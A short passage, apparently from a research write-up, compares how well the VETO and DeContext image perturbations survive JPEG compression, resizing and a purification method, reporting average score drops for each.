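VETO dropped 28 points on average after processing and DeContext only 5, which fits the idea that a larger perturbation is harder to remove. VETO still did better on average, at a quarter of the radius, because its loss function was much more effective to begin with. Its lead disappeared under JPEG compression followed by resizing, which Grebe and colleagues use to imitate a social media upload. Both methods did considerably worse against the purifier from the AntiPure tests than against these ordinary changes.
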